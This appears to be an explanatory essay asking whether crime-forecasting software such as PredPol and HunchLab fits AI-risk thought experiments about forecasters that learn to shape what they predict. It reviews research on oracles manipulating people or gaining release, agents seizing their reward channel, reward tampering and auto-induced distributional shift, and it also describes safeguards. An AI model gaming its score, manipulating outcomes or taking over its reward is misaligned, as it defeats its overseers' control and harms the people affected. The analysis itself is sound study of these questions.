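# Does predictive policing software resemble the agent in AI-risk thought experiments?

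## The agent that the thought experiments assume, and five conditions for recognising it

Predictive policing is the use of software to estimate where, when or around whom crime will occur, so that police can act beforehand. There are two main kinds of program. A hotspot forecaster ranks places and times by how much crime it predicts police will record. A person-based risk list ranks people by their predicted involvement in crime, as offenders or as victims. Both kinds learn from past records, and their predictions influence later policing.

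Most criticism of predictive policing software concerns bias. Police records reflect where officers looked as well as where offences took place, so a program that learns from them may send officers back to the same streets. Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI raise a stranger worry, that a system scored on its forecasts and able to influence the events it forecasts might learn to bring about events that give it a good score. Whether crime forecasting is an example, as it appears to be, depends on details of scoring and training that are usually taken for granted in these arguments.

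### The thought experiment

Applied to policing, the argument goes like this:

1. A police department buys a program that forecasts crime. Its makers score it by how well the forecasts match the records that follow.
2. The department sends patrols where the program points. The patrols may deter offenders, and they also put more offences on the books, because officers are there to see them.
3. This goes on for years, and the makers keep training the program on the new records. After some patterns of deployment the records turn out more plentiful, or more regular, and the program scores better.
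4. Training keeps whatever scores well. The forecasts drift towards those patterns of deployment, and a system that everybody meant as a forecaster ends up managing the thing it forecasts.

Nobody in this story asked for more crime, and the program doesn't have to be malicious. Saying that the program "prefers" some deployments is shorthand for saying that training has made certain outputs more frequent because of their consequences.

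### What the published versions assume

Similar published stories mostly deal with markets, companies and news feeds. The closest is "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. In it, a forecasting system designed to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy, and stocks rise. This takes little planning by the system, because a learner that only corrects itself towards whatever came true can settle on self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them.

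*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. Everitt and colleagues model the system as choosing whichever answer maximises its expected reward, and conclude from a diagram of causes and effects that it has an incentive to influence the world as well as describe it.

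In other versions, the agent makes the world easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start from a recommender whose score depends on predicting what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are until they are easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes testing for a similar tendency by telling a predictive model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, asking which experiment they will run next and with what result, and checking whether it tends to predict simple ones.

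Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, assume far more. They define an Oracle as an AI that can only answer questions, and they model it as an arbitrarily superintelligent reward maximiser. They stipulate that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release, and that release brings the highest possible reward, so the Oracle gives that answer. They make these pessimistic assumptions deliberately, because a safeguard that holds against the worst Oracle should also hold against weaker ones. But the assumptions give no grounds for thinking that a weak system would manipulate anybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark in passing that weak manipulative Oracles already exist, in the form of news aggregators that reinforce their users' views. That claim needs a separate argument, because a news feed could reinforce users' views without having any incentive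 to do so.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) replaces the stipulated reward for escaping with a goal that the agent has to learn. People send the agent a reward when the world is in a state they like, and it must work out whether what counts is the state of the world or the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take over the sending. The argument assumes an advanced agent that plans in an environment it does not fully know, forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, and can test them easily. The equivalent in policing would be a program that has worked out that its score comes from entries in a database, whatever happened on the street.

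*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes agents that rewrite the code that computes their reward or corrupt the human feedback behind it. A forecaster that edited its own scoring code would be an example, but one that changed the records by moving patrols would alter only the data that the code reads.

Researchers dispute how much of this follows from training on a reward. A program rewarded for winning at chess may become good at chess without representing the reward internally. This objection does not apply to the weaker versions of the story, which require only a system whose outputs change the world, a score that depends on the changed world, and some process that makes high-scoring outputs more common.

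### Crime and the record of crime

Police software has access only to recorded crime, meaning the offences that somebody entered in police records. Some of these are reported incidents, such as a burglary that a resident phones in. Others are discovered incidents, such as a drug sale that an officer happens to see. Moving a patrol changes the number of discovered incidents almost at once. It can also change the number of reported incidents, for instance by deterring burglars, but the effect is weaker.

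These effects can work against each other, so that crime falls while recorded crime rises. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* sets out the usual economic reasoning about deterrence: a patrol makes a would-be offender think arrest is more likely, which makes the crime less attractive and so less likely. In an invented example, a district has 100 offences a month. Residents report 40 of them and officers discover another 5, so the records show 45. After the department doubles the patrols, offences fall to 95. Residents report the same share as before (38), but officers now discover 10, so the records show 48.

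*Watching the Watchers*, an essay on crime prediction, describes the same distortion: heavy policing of a neighbourhood produces more contacts with the police, which look like a higher crime rate. The forecasting study it discusses used only events that officers had not initiated, plus serious violent crimes however they came to light. The essay calls this a partial remedy for bias. It would also reduce what a forecaster could gain by moving patrols, since most incidents that officers discover themselves would no longer count.

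So "inflating crime" can mean causing offences or causing records. The thought experiment works with either, but it is much easier to add records by sending officers to look for crime than to get anyone to commit a burglary.

### A feedback loop is not an incentive

Suppose a forecaster gives district A a share *f* of the city's expected crime, and patrols follow the forecast. Because the patrolling officers observe more of the crime in A, its share of the new records is slightly larger, say *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*). The makers refit the program to these records, it forecasts the larger share, and the cycle repeats. The gap between A's share and 100 per cent shrinks by one per cent each time, so if A starts with half the city's recorded crime, it has three quarters after 69 rounds. Refitting to the records is enough to produce this growth, without any person or training procedure comparing forecasts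 by their effect on the records.

This is a feedback loop, an effect of using the forecasts. An incentive is a reason for the behaviour to be selected. Here, that would mean that output that changes the records earns a better score, and that later versions of the system produce such output because of that score. To distinguish the effect from the incentive, Krueger and colleagues call the effect auto-induced distributional shift, which covers any change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be harmless or welcome. Their example is a collision alarm that, when it works, helps drivers avoid the crash it predicted.

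A feedback loop and a system acting on an incentive can produce the same map of patrols, so you can't tell from the map alone which produced it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for telling an aim from a side effect. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so the money was his aim. He would still light it if the car were going to be wrecked anyway, so wrecking the car was a side effect.

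For patrols, suppose the rise in recorded crime were guaranteed wherever the officers went. A planner that had been sending them to district A to produce that rise would now do just as well with another plan, while a program that only copied old records would keep sending them to A. The test needs a system that adapts when circumstances change. Ward and colleagues show that judging an agent's intention from its behaviour gives the same result as judging it from the agent's own model of the world if the agent is robustly optimal, which is a demanding condition for a crime forecaster.

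A system can also stand to gain from a behaviour without pursuing it, and Krueger and colleagues define four terms to make this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training experience. It is *hidden* if the learner would not, however much of both it had, and *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. These definitions concern only what a learner comes to do, so they don't depend on the disputed question of whether trained systems represent their reward.

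Suppose a forecaster's makers care about its yearly hit rate, the share of flagged places where crime then turns up in the records. If crowding patrols into a few blocks would raise that rate, there is an incentive to crowd them. The incentive stays hidden if training only fits each night's forecast to that night's records. Training that compares whole years may reveal it, though a program with two years of noisy data might still never pursue it. The behaviour can also occur when the incentive is hidden. The loop in district A, for example, doesn't need an incentive to run.

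### The five conditions

A forecaster that learns to inflate crime because inflating crime pays has to meet five conditions: control, live score, horizon, learnability and direction.

Control means that the system's output determines where officers go or what they record. Software that assigns patrol cars to blocks has control as long as officers follow the assignments. A risk map that sergeants ignore does not, however well its forecasts score.

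Even a system with complete control cannot improve its results by using that control unless it also has a live score, meaning that training or selection uses outcomes that the system's output changed. A version that would inflate recorded crime can score better for doing so if the makers test it on this week's records, but not if they test every version on records from ten years ago, which this week's patrols cannot change.

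Armstrong and O'Rourke base a safeguard on this point. With some small probability, an automatic process hides the Oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and gives the reward. Otherwise people read the answer and the Oracle gets no reward. The reward is *R* = *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the process hid the answer and 0 if not, *F* is the outcome, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that is highest on average when the answer is the true expected value. The Oracle therefore maximises its expected reward by stating the outcome to expect if nobody reads its answer.

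They tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company due to make 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on the published ones. That error would be a defect for investors, but a police department might not mind, since it arguably wants to know what crime would occur without forecast-led patrols. Everitt and colleagues describe the method as separating ability from incentive, because the system can influence the world when people read its answer but is rewarded only when nobody does.

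The horizon is how far into the future an output's effects still count towards the score of whatever produced it. It must be at least as long as the effect takes to arrive. Putting extra officers on a corner tonight leads to extra discovered incidents tonight, so a horizon of one night is enough. Steering patrols for a year to make next year's records plentiful and regular requires a horizon of more than a year. In both cases the score must also credit the output with having changed the records. Ordinary fitting does not do this, because it moves the forecast towards the record and treats the record as given. Limiting the horizon is an old safety idea. Armstrong and O'Rourke require it for a second design, an Oracle that may only choose from a short list of answers, because a series of individually harmless answers could otherwise add up to a dangerous one.

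Learnability requires that the system can find the effect, either by trying different deployments and getting feedback on the results, or by having a world model good enough to work it out in advance. If a department drives the same routes every week, the system has no different deployments to compare. Even with varied routes, if the monthly count on a beat normally varies by ten either way, three extra discovered incidents a month could take years to detect. The published thought experiments rely on superintelligence most for this condition, because they assume that an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle can find the effect despite such obstacles.

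The remaining condition is direction, meaning that more recorded crime has to raise the score. Whether it does depends on how the forecaster is scored. Suppose incidents on a block arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week (a Poisson process) and the forecaster knows λ. Its average squared error is then also λ, which is ten times as large for a block with ten expected incidents as for a block with one, so more recorded crime worsens a score based on squared error. More recorded crime improves the score if the forecaster is judged by hit rate, because the chance that a flagged block has at least one incident is 1 − e^(−λ), which is about 10 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 63 per cent at λ = 1.

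Hit rates also count some successes as failures. If a patrol scares off a burglar on a flagged block, the prediction helped prevent a crime but is scored as a miss. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, discusses a similar case, the prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh, after which the inhabitants repented and the city survived. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that when people ask AI oracles about future risks, they want predictions that negate themselves.

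The argument fails if any of the five conditions is missing. There is no incentive to inflate crime if the learner has no control over it, if there is no live score to gain from it, or if inflating it lowers the score. If the horizon is too short, the incentive exists but the learner cannot detect it. Without learnability, the learner never comes to pursue it.

The horizon is the easiest condition to misjudge, because it can come from an outer loop rather than from the forecaster itself. An outer loop is a second selection process that chooses among learners or settings by how well they performed over time. Suppose a vendor runs ten versions of a forecaster in ten districts. Each version refits every night and is scored only on that night's results. At the end of the year, the vendor keeps the version with the best annual hit rate and copies it to the other districts. Although no version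 looked ahead, one whose quirks happened to increase the number of recorded crimes over the year is more likely to be kept. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding an outer loop could make learners respond to an incentive that had not affected them without it. A person can also act as the outer loop. A procurement officer who renews whichever contract shows the best yearly figures does so, though very slowly, with one decision a year and a handful of products to choose from.

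## PredPol, later Geolitica: a forecaster of crime hotspots

PredPol was software that forecast crime hotspots. It grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. According to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, it became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. The company that sold it, also called PredPol, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

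On the surface, PredPol matches the program in the thought experiment. It forecast where crime would occur, departments could send patrols to those places, and it retrained every day on the newest records. Its designers also published the mathematics, so anyone can check what the training rewarded.

### How the program made a forecast

PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes further tremors nearby more likely for a while, and burglaries cluster in a similar way, since a street that has just had one is more likely than usual to have another soon. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version used in the trials. The product the company sold later may have differed in its details.

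1. Once an hour, software on the police server sends new crime reports to the company's servers, with the address, date, time and type of each crime. The servers turn each address into a point on a map.
2. A grid divides the city into cells of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and each crime falls into one cell.
3. At 4 a.m. the program re-estimates its parameters from the previous 365 days of reports.
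4. It calculates an expected rate of crime for every cell and ranks the cells.
5. The top 20 cells for each shift become boxes on a map, which commanders print and hand to officers.

Within a cell, the expected rate of recorded crime at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all earlier crimes in that cell, at times *t*ᵢ. The background rate μ differs from cell to cell but stays constant over time. Each recorded crime adds a boost that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. Added up over all future time, one boost comes to θ, so θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.

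In an example cell with invented values, μ is 0.02 crimes a day (about seven a year), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Each recorded crime then adds a boost that starts at 0.02 (θ × ω) and halves about every seven days. If the police recorded one burglary in the cell yesterday and another eight days ago, yesterday's adds 0.02 × e^(−0.1), or 0.0181, and the older one adds 0.02 × e^(−0.8), or 0.0090. The total is 0.0471 crimes a day, more than twice the background rate, but the chance of a crime during a 12-hour shift is still only about 2 per cent.

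To fit the parameters, the program has to separate background crimes from aftershocks, but police reports don't record which are which. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps. The first step divides each crime among its possible origins. If a third burglary happened in the example cell right now, the program would count it as 0.425 of a background crime (0.02 divided by 0.0471), 0.384 of an aftershock of yesterday's burglary and 0.191 of an aftershock of the older one. The second step re-estimates the parameters from these fractions. The new θ is the share of all crimes that count as aftershocks, the new ω is one divided by the average wait between a crime and its aftershocks, and each cell's new μ is its number of background crimes divided by the length of the period. The program repeats both steps until the values settle.

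This procedure maximises the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the records of the past year. The calculation includes neither patrols nor the program's own past forecasts. Mohler and colleagues mention that police may interrupt a run of aftershock crimes and that the model leaves this out. The program calculates nothing beyond the coming shifts. If officers sat in a box every night and the burglars stayed away, the program's only evidence would be a drop in burglary reports, and it would lower its estimate there.

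### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from people with a stake in it. Five of the 2015 paper's seven authors held stock in the company, as the paper discloses, and two of those five, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded it. The other two authors worked for the police forces where the trials took place, the LAPD and Kent Police in England.

Every day the program and a human crime analyst each marked the same number of boxes on a map, usually 20 per 12-hour shift. The researchers scored each map on days when officers did not have it, so that patrols would not affect the measured accuracy. In Kent, officers never received either map. In the LAPD's Southwest Division, a random draw each day decided which map officers received, and the researchers scored the other one.

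| Division | Recorded crimes inside the program's boxes | Recorded crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 per cent of crime in Southwest and 0.1 per cent in the Kent divisions. Both the program and the analysts did far better than chance, and the program's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

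The researchers also tested whether acting on the boxes reduced crime. This test ran only in three Los Angeles divisions, between November 2011 and January 2013. The divisions' test days total 510, though their trial periods partly overlapped. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds of map. Officers had instructions to spend their free time on shift in the boxes and to police whatever they found there. On days with the program's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a reduction of 7.4 per cent. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

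This result is weaker than the one on accuracy. The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they have less free time on days with a lot of crime, which could produce the same pattern without any deterrence. A direct comparison of the days shows almost no difference. In Foothill Division, where each kind of map was used on 62 days, the police recorded 346 crimes on the program's days and 347 on the analyst's. The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, which samples of that size could easily miss.

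### Leaked forecasts and a test in New Jersey

In 2021 The Markup, working with Gizmodo, published what it called the first independent study of PredPol's actual predictions across the country. Gizmodo had found the predictions on a cloud server the company had left open. The reporters analysed more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments and found that they were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents.

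The company has repeatedly rejected this kind of criticism, saying that its algorithm uses no data on race. A 2018 study led by one of its founders estimated that PredPol would have directed two to four times as much patrolling at Latino residents of Indianapolis as at white residents. The study also proposed a version with smaller disparities and somewhat lower accuracy. The chief executive told The Markup that the company did not adopt this version because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" with the most crime victims.

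We can't tell from the disparity alone whether the program had an incentive to cause it. The arrest data are more relevant to the thought experiment. In the 11 departments that released them, the arrest rate in a targeted area was the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Arrests are a crude measure of patrol, but if officers had been rushing to the targeted areas and finding crime there, the rates should have differed.

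Only one of the 38 departments, in Plainfield, New Jersey, gave the reporters more than a couple of days of data on whether officers had visited the boxes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) uses these data to check the forecasts against crime reports. Between late February and mid-December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people. Each was for one type of crime in a box roughly 500 feet wide during a shift of just under 12 hours. The reporters excluded the 129 predictions that coincided with a patrol, because an officer's presence might have prevented the crime, and widened the boxes to 600 feet to err in the software's favor.

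Of the 5,722 remaining predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 per cent) matched a reported crime. For burglary the figure was 0.1 per cent. Adding the patrolled boxes back made no significant difference. Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment.

These figures are correct but easy to misread. The Markup also measured the share of crimes that the program predicted, and found that 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the relevant types, or 10 per cent, happened in a box where the program had predicted them. Mohler and colleagues reported the same kind of percentage, and their best result was slightly lower, though the boxes probably covered more of a city as small as Plainfield than of the Kent divisions. The share of correct boxes was also low in the Southwest trial, where 46 crimes fell inside the program's boxes over 117 days with 40 boxes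 a day, or about one for every hundred boxes. The share was tiny in both places because serious crime is rare on any one block in any one shift, so a program can rank blocks much better than chance even if 99 out of 100 boxes have no crime.

### The end of the company, and forecasting in 2026

The LAPD dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. The Plainfield police also stopped using it. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) quotes a captain there who doubts that his department used it much, "if at all". The article also reports that Geolitica was to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but not its senior leadership, began acquiring some of its intellectual property, and moved its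 customers to SoundThinking's own patrol platform, ResourceRouter. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company planned to use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought any of its crime prediction technology or source code.

Geolitica had already been moving away from forecasting. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automatic daily guidance on where to patrol, and San Ramon chose the cheapest.

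The R Street Institute concludes that stand-alone predictive policing has "largely receded" and that its methods have moved into broader packages of police technology. SoundThinking (2025) claims that the number of ResourceRouter customers more than doubled in 2024, though part of that growth may come from departments that switched from Geolitica. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned predictive policing in 2020. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, which does not describe a program that ranks squares on a map.

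There is still little evidence that forecasting crime locations works. R Street cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime from a forecasting model the police department had built itself. It also cites a 2024 systematic review in which only six of the 161 studies screened met the strictest standard of evidence. (In summarising the 2015 trials, R Street credits PredPol with reducing crime in Kent as well as Los Angeles, but the Kent trial tested only accuracy.) R Street is more positive about risk terrain modelling, which estimates risk from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Patrols should also distort these forecasts less, because extra officers can change crime records but not the location of these features.

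### Testing PredPol against the five conditions

PredPol's control over patrols varied by department. During the Los Angeles trials, officers with the program's map spent a combined average of about ten hours a day in each division inside its boxes. In Plainfield, patrols entered about one box in 184, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

Officers who follow every box give the program's output real effects on the records, but they don't give the program any way of selecting an output for the sake of those effects. Their obedience is therefore not enough for the thought experiment, even if it means that the program controls them in practice, whatever anybody intended. Suppose that in the example cell above, an officer on patrol tonight catches a burglar whom nobody would otherwise have reported. Tomorrow the expected rate in that cell will be 0.063 a day instead of 0.045.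 The cell moves up the ranking, the patrol comes back, and the retraining loop is running, as it does in the simulations of PredPol that a later section describes. But the program would have made the same calculation if a resident had phoned in the burglary and no officer had been near.

The Los Angeles forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which the police mostly hear about from victims. Even if officers followed every forecast, their patrols would add few newly discovered crimes to the records, so they would change the records mainly by deterring thieves.

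Where officers followed the map, PredPol's predictions could affect its own score, because each morning it was fitted to reports that earlier patrols might have altered. The trials largely avoided this problem by scoring the program only on days when officers had the analyst's map. This closely resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's safeguard, in which an Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The separation was incomplete because officers still patrolled the analyst's boxes, and about 9 per cent of the analyst's and PredPol's boxes overlapped. It also applied only to the evaluation, while the program continued to train on everything the police recorded.

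PredPol clearly lacks the long horizon of the agent in the thought experiments. The software is fitted by finding the parameters that make last year's records most probable, taking those records as given. The fitting does not reward tonight's forecast for changing tonight's records, let alone next year's. Running the program for a decade would not lengthen its horizon, because each morning it would only fit past records again with newer data.

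PredPol fails on learnability too. Its model consists of a background rate for each cell plus θ and ω, and none of these can represent the effect of patrols on the number of reports. More data or faster computers would not change that. The program also never moved a box to find out what would happen if officers went somewhere else. It moved boxes when the records changed. In the Southwest trial, 97 per cent of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62 per cent were still in place 30 days later, compared with 27 and 3 per cent for the analyst's boxes.

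It isn't clear what it would mean for more crime to improve PredPol's training score. The score is a likelihood, which is used to compare parameter values on the same records and gives no stable ranking of different records. For example, a model might have the correct rates for two districts, one averaging one crime a day and the other three. If time is measured in days, the average log-likelihood per day is −1 for the first district and about 0.3 for the second, so the district with more crime scores higher. If time is measured in hours, the daily averages are about −4.2 and −9.2, so the district with more crime scores lower.

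The researchers judged the program by the share of crime that fell inside its boxes, with a higher share counting as better. Extra records inside the boxes raise this share, and successful deterrence lowers it. In Southwest the share was 4.7 per cent when officers did not have the program's map and 3.9 per cent when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected a fall, but the difference amounts to eight crimes and could easily be chance. If deterrence caused the fall, selecting a program by this measure would have penalised it for sending officers to the right places.

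An outer loop that selected between versions of the software could in principle have supplied what the daily fit lacked, but there is little sign of one. Mohler and colleagues describe their choice of a 365-day window as subjective, and they chose the size of the boxes to match a city block. Neither choice came from comparing versions on live results. Customers did exert some selection by renewing or cancelling contracts, but they were paying for less crime. Atlanta, for instance, expanded PredPol across the city after recorded crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in the two zones where it had tried the software. This slow selection would favour a program that reduced recorded crime.

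Mohler and colleagues proposed two improvements that would have made PredPol more like the agent in the thought experiment. One was to include the times and places of patrols in the model, so that it could represent how patrols affect the records. The other was to replace likelihood with a measure such as the percentage of crime inside the flagged boxes, which would rise if more crime were recorded there. Even with both changes, the program would still be matching its forecasts to past records. To reward a forecast for changing the records, the makers would also have to run different versions in the field, let officers follow each version's map, and keep the one with the best results.

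## HunchLab and ResourceRouter: from forecasts to patrol assignments

HunchLab forecast crime hotspots and also planned patrols. PredPol marked a fixed number of boxes on a map, whereas HunchLab chose areas to patrol based on how many officers and cars a department had available. Azavea, a mapping software company in Philadelphia, previewed this version in 2013. Its customers included the police in Philadelphia, St. Louis County and, later, Chicago.

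The software's forecaster learned from past records how much crime to expect in each place, and its allocator turned the forecasts into patrol assignments, which Azavea called missions. Azavea also designed a feature to learn from results which policing tactics worked. If a police department ever used it, that feature is the closest any of these products came to the agent in the thought experiments.

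### The forecaster

HunchLab divides a city into square cells and forecasts each type of crime in each cell, hour by hour. In an example from Upturn, a technology policy group in Washington, about 12,000 cells, each 500 feet across, cover Lincoln, Nebraska. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so the software has about 312 million combinations of cell and hour to learn from.

For each combination, the program knows the cell's crime history, the weather, the day of the week, any holidays or sporting events, and how far away the nearest bar or school is. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*, which the company sent to the New York Police Department (NYPD) in about December 2015, explains how the program gets from these variables to a forecast:

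1. The program takes a random part of the data and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the hours and places with crime from those without. One question might be whether the cell had a crime in the past year, and the next whether it had one in the past week.
2. It builds a second tree to predict the errors of the first, then a third to correct what remains, and so on several hundred times, concentrating on the examples it keeps getting wrong. This is called boosting.
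3. It repeats the process with some data held back, to find how many trees give the best forecasts on data the trees have not seen. In Azavea's example the best number is 53 out of 100.
4. The trees give the probability of at least one crime. A second statistical model converts this into an expected number of crimes and corrects any general error, such as forecasting slightly too much crime on Tuesdays.
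5. The program tests several versions on the most recent records, which it has kept out of training. It then rebuilds the best version with those records included.

Upturn puts the period held back in the last step at 28 days, but Azavea told the NYPD that it was 90.

The boosting step minimises the AdaBoost loss, which is e^(−*yF*) for each example. Here *y* is 1 if the records show a crime and −1 if they don't, and *F* is the sum of the trees' outputs. The forecast probability of a crime is 1/(1 + e^(−2*F*)). If *F* is −2, that probability is 1.8 per cent, and the loss is 0.14 if the records show no crime and 7.4 if they show one. Training adjusts *F* and treats *y* as given, as PredPol's training did.

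In the final test, the program measures, among other things, the share of crimes that fell in the top-ranked 1 per cent of places and times. It compares its versions with six simple methods that a crime analyst could use, such as counting the crimes in each cell over the past 28 days. In slides that Azavea presented to the NYPD, Heffner (2016) listed results of 91 to 96 per cent for nine types of incident. These appear to be average rankings, so 95 per cent would mean that crimes happened, on average, in cells ranked above 95 per cent of the others, not that 95 per cent of the forecasts came true.

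Azavea argued that weather, bars and other non-crime data make the forecasts more robust when patrols prevent crime in the areas the software picks, which lowers the number of crimes recorded there. The extra data should help, as in risk terrain modelling, but the program still learns from police records how much weight to give a nearby bar. If it sends officers to streets with bars and they find more offences there, it may raise its forecast near every bar in the city, including bars that officers never visited.

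### The allocator

The second stage begins with two numbers that the police department supplies for each type of crime. The severity weight represents how important it is to prevent that crime. Departments could base it on estimates of what each crime costs society or on sentencing guidelines. The patrol-efficacy setting represents how much the department believes patrols can do about that crime. Azavea told the NYPD that the software would reflect that burglaries are more common than homicides, but that how much more it matters to prevent one than the other is "a rather moral question".

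In Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), a guide to the software, the rest of the procedure is a sorting exercise. The program combines the forecasts according to the department's priorities, divides the result for each area by the patrol effort that the area needs, ranks the areas, and goes down the list until it runs out of officers. The simplest formula that fits this description is

priority = Σ (severity × efficacy × forecast crimes) / patrol effort

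where the sum runs over the types of crime.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A department gives robbery a severity of 10 and an efficacy of 0.5, so each forecast robbery counts for 5 points. Burglary has a severity of 4 and an efficacy of 0.25, so each forecast burglary counts for 1 point. The department has four car-hours to assign this shift.

| Area | Forecast robberies | Forecast burglaries | Car-hours needed | Priority | Priority if burglary efficacy is 0.05 |
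|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mall | 0.010 | 0.120 | 1 | 0.170 | 0.074 |
| North | 0.020 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.110 |
| Station | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.120 | 0.104 |
| Park | 0.015 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The program sends patrols to Mall, North and Station, which use up the four hours. If a commander decides that patrols rarely prevent burglaries and lowers that setting to 0.05, the forecasts stay the same, but Mall drops from first place to last. The patrols then go to North, Station and Park, and the area with the most forecast crime gets none.

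Azavea claimed that this procedure "maximizes the impact of patrols". That is true only if the efficacy settings are right, and Azavea describes no step in which the software checks them against actual results. So HunchLab learned how much recorded crime to expect, but people decided how much each crime mattered and how effective to assume patrols would be. A fixed rule then used these inputs to assign patrols.

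Azavea also claimed that with severity weights based on sentencing guidelines, the system would be "optimizing to reduce the incarceration rate". It reasoned that these weights send patrols where the predicted crimes carry the most prison time, and that patrols prevent crime. But if the officers make arrests there instead of deterring offenders, the same weights could raise the incarceration rate. The software would not correct for this, because the rule doesn't use the number of people who go to prison.

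### Advisor, the feature that would have learned tactics

At first, people decided what officers should do in a mission area. Azavea's 2014 guide describes analysts and commanders writing tactics for particular crimes and places, and the software passing those tactics on to officers.

In January 2016, Heffner's slides introduced a more ambitious feature, called Advisor, under the title "New Developments". The example was residential burglary. For each mission, Advisor would recommend a high-visibility patrol, a foot patrol, or a foot patrol that also handed out literature. It would track the outcomes and would balance using the current "best" response with "exploring the other options".

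This is a standard learning problem called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. The gambler could miss the best machine by always playing the one that has done best so far, but would waste money by playing them all equally. A simple solution is to play the best machine so far nine times out of ten and a random one the tenth time. Heffner's slides don't give Advisor's rule or what counted as a good outcome, but any such rule would be a policy learned from the results of the program's own recommendations, unlike anything else in HunchLab.

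There is little evidence that any police department used Advisor. Only weeks earlier, Azavea had sent the NYPD long written answers that explain the forecasts and missions in detail but don't mention Advisor. An earlier project with the NYPD was a test of the forecasts' accuracy, which Williamson arranged in emails with Heffner that September (Williamson 2015). Heffner's slides credit the police in Greensboro, North Carolina, who had experimented with HunchLab, for some material shown just before Advisor. Azavea's description of that experiment covers changes in crime and in officers' behaviour, not a program that learned tactics.

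According to Upturn, a companion product offered officers a choice of tactics, and HunchLab hoped to measure "eventually" which tactic worked best. The strongest claim is in LittleSis' *HunchLab*, an entry in an online database of organisations. Its undated blurb, apparently written by the vendor, advertises features that "determine which tactics work and which don't". This could describe Advisor or a report that a person reads.

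The documents show that Azavea designed a tactic learner, Advisor, and pitched it to a large customer, but not that it ever chose a tactic for a real patrol. Even in the pitch, Advisor chose only what officers would do in an area, after the fixed rule had determined where to send them.

### Tests in Philadelphia and Chicago

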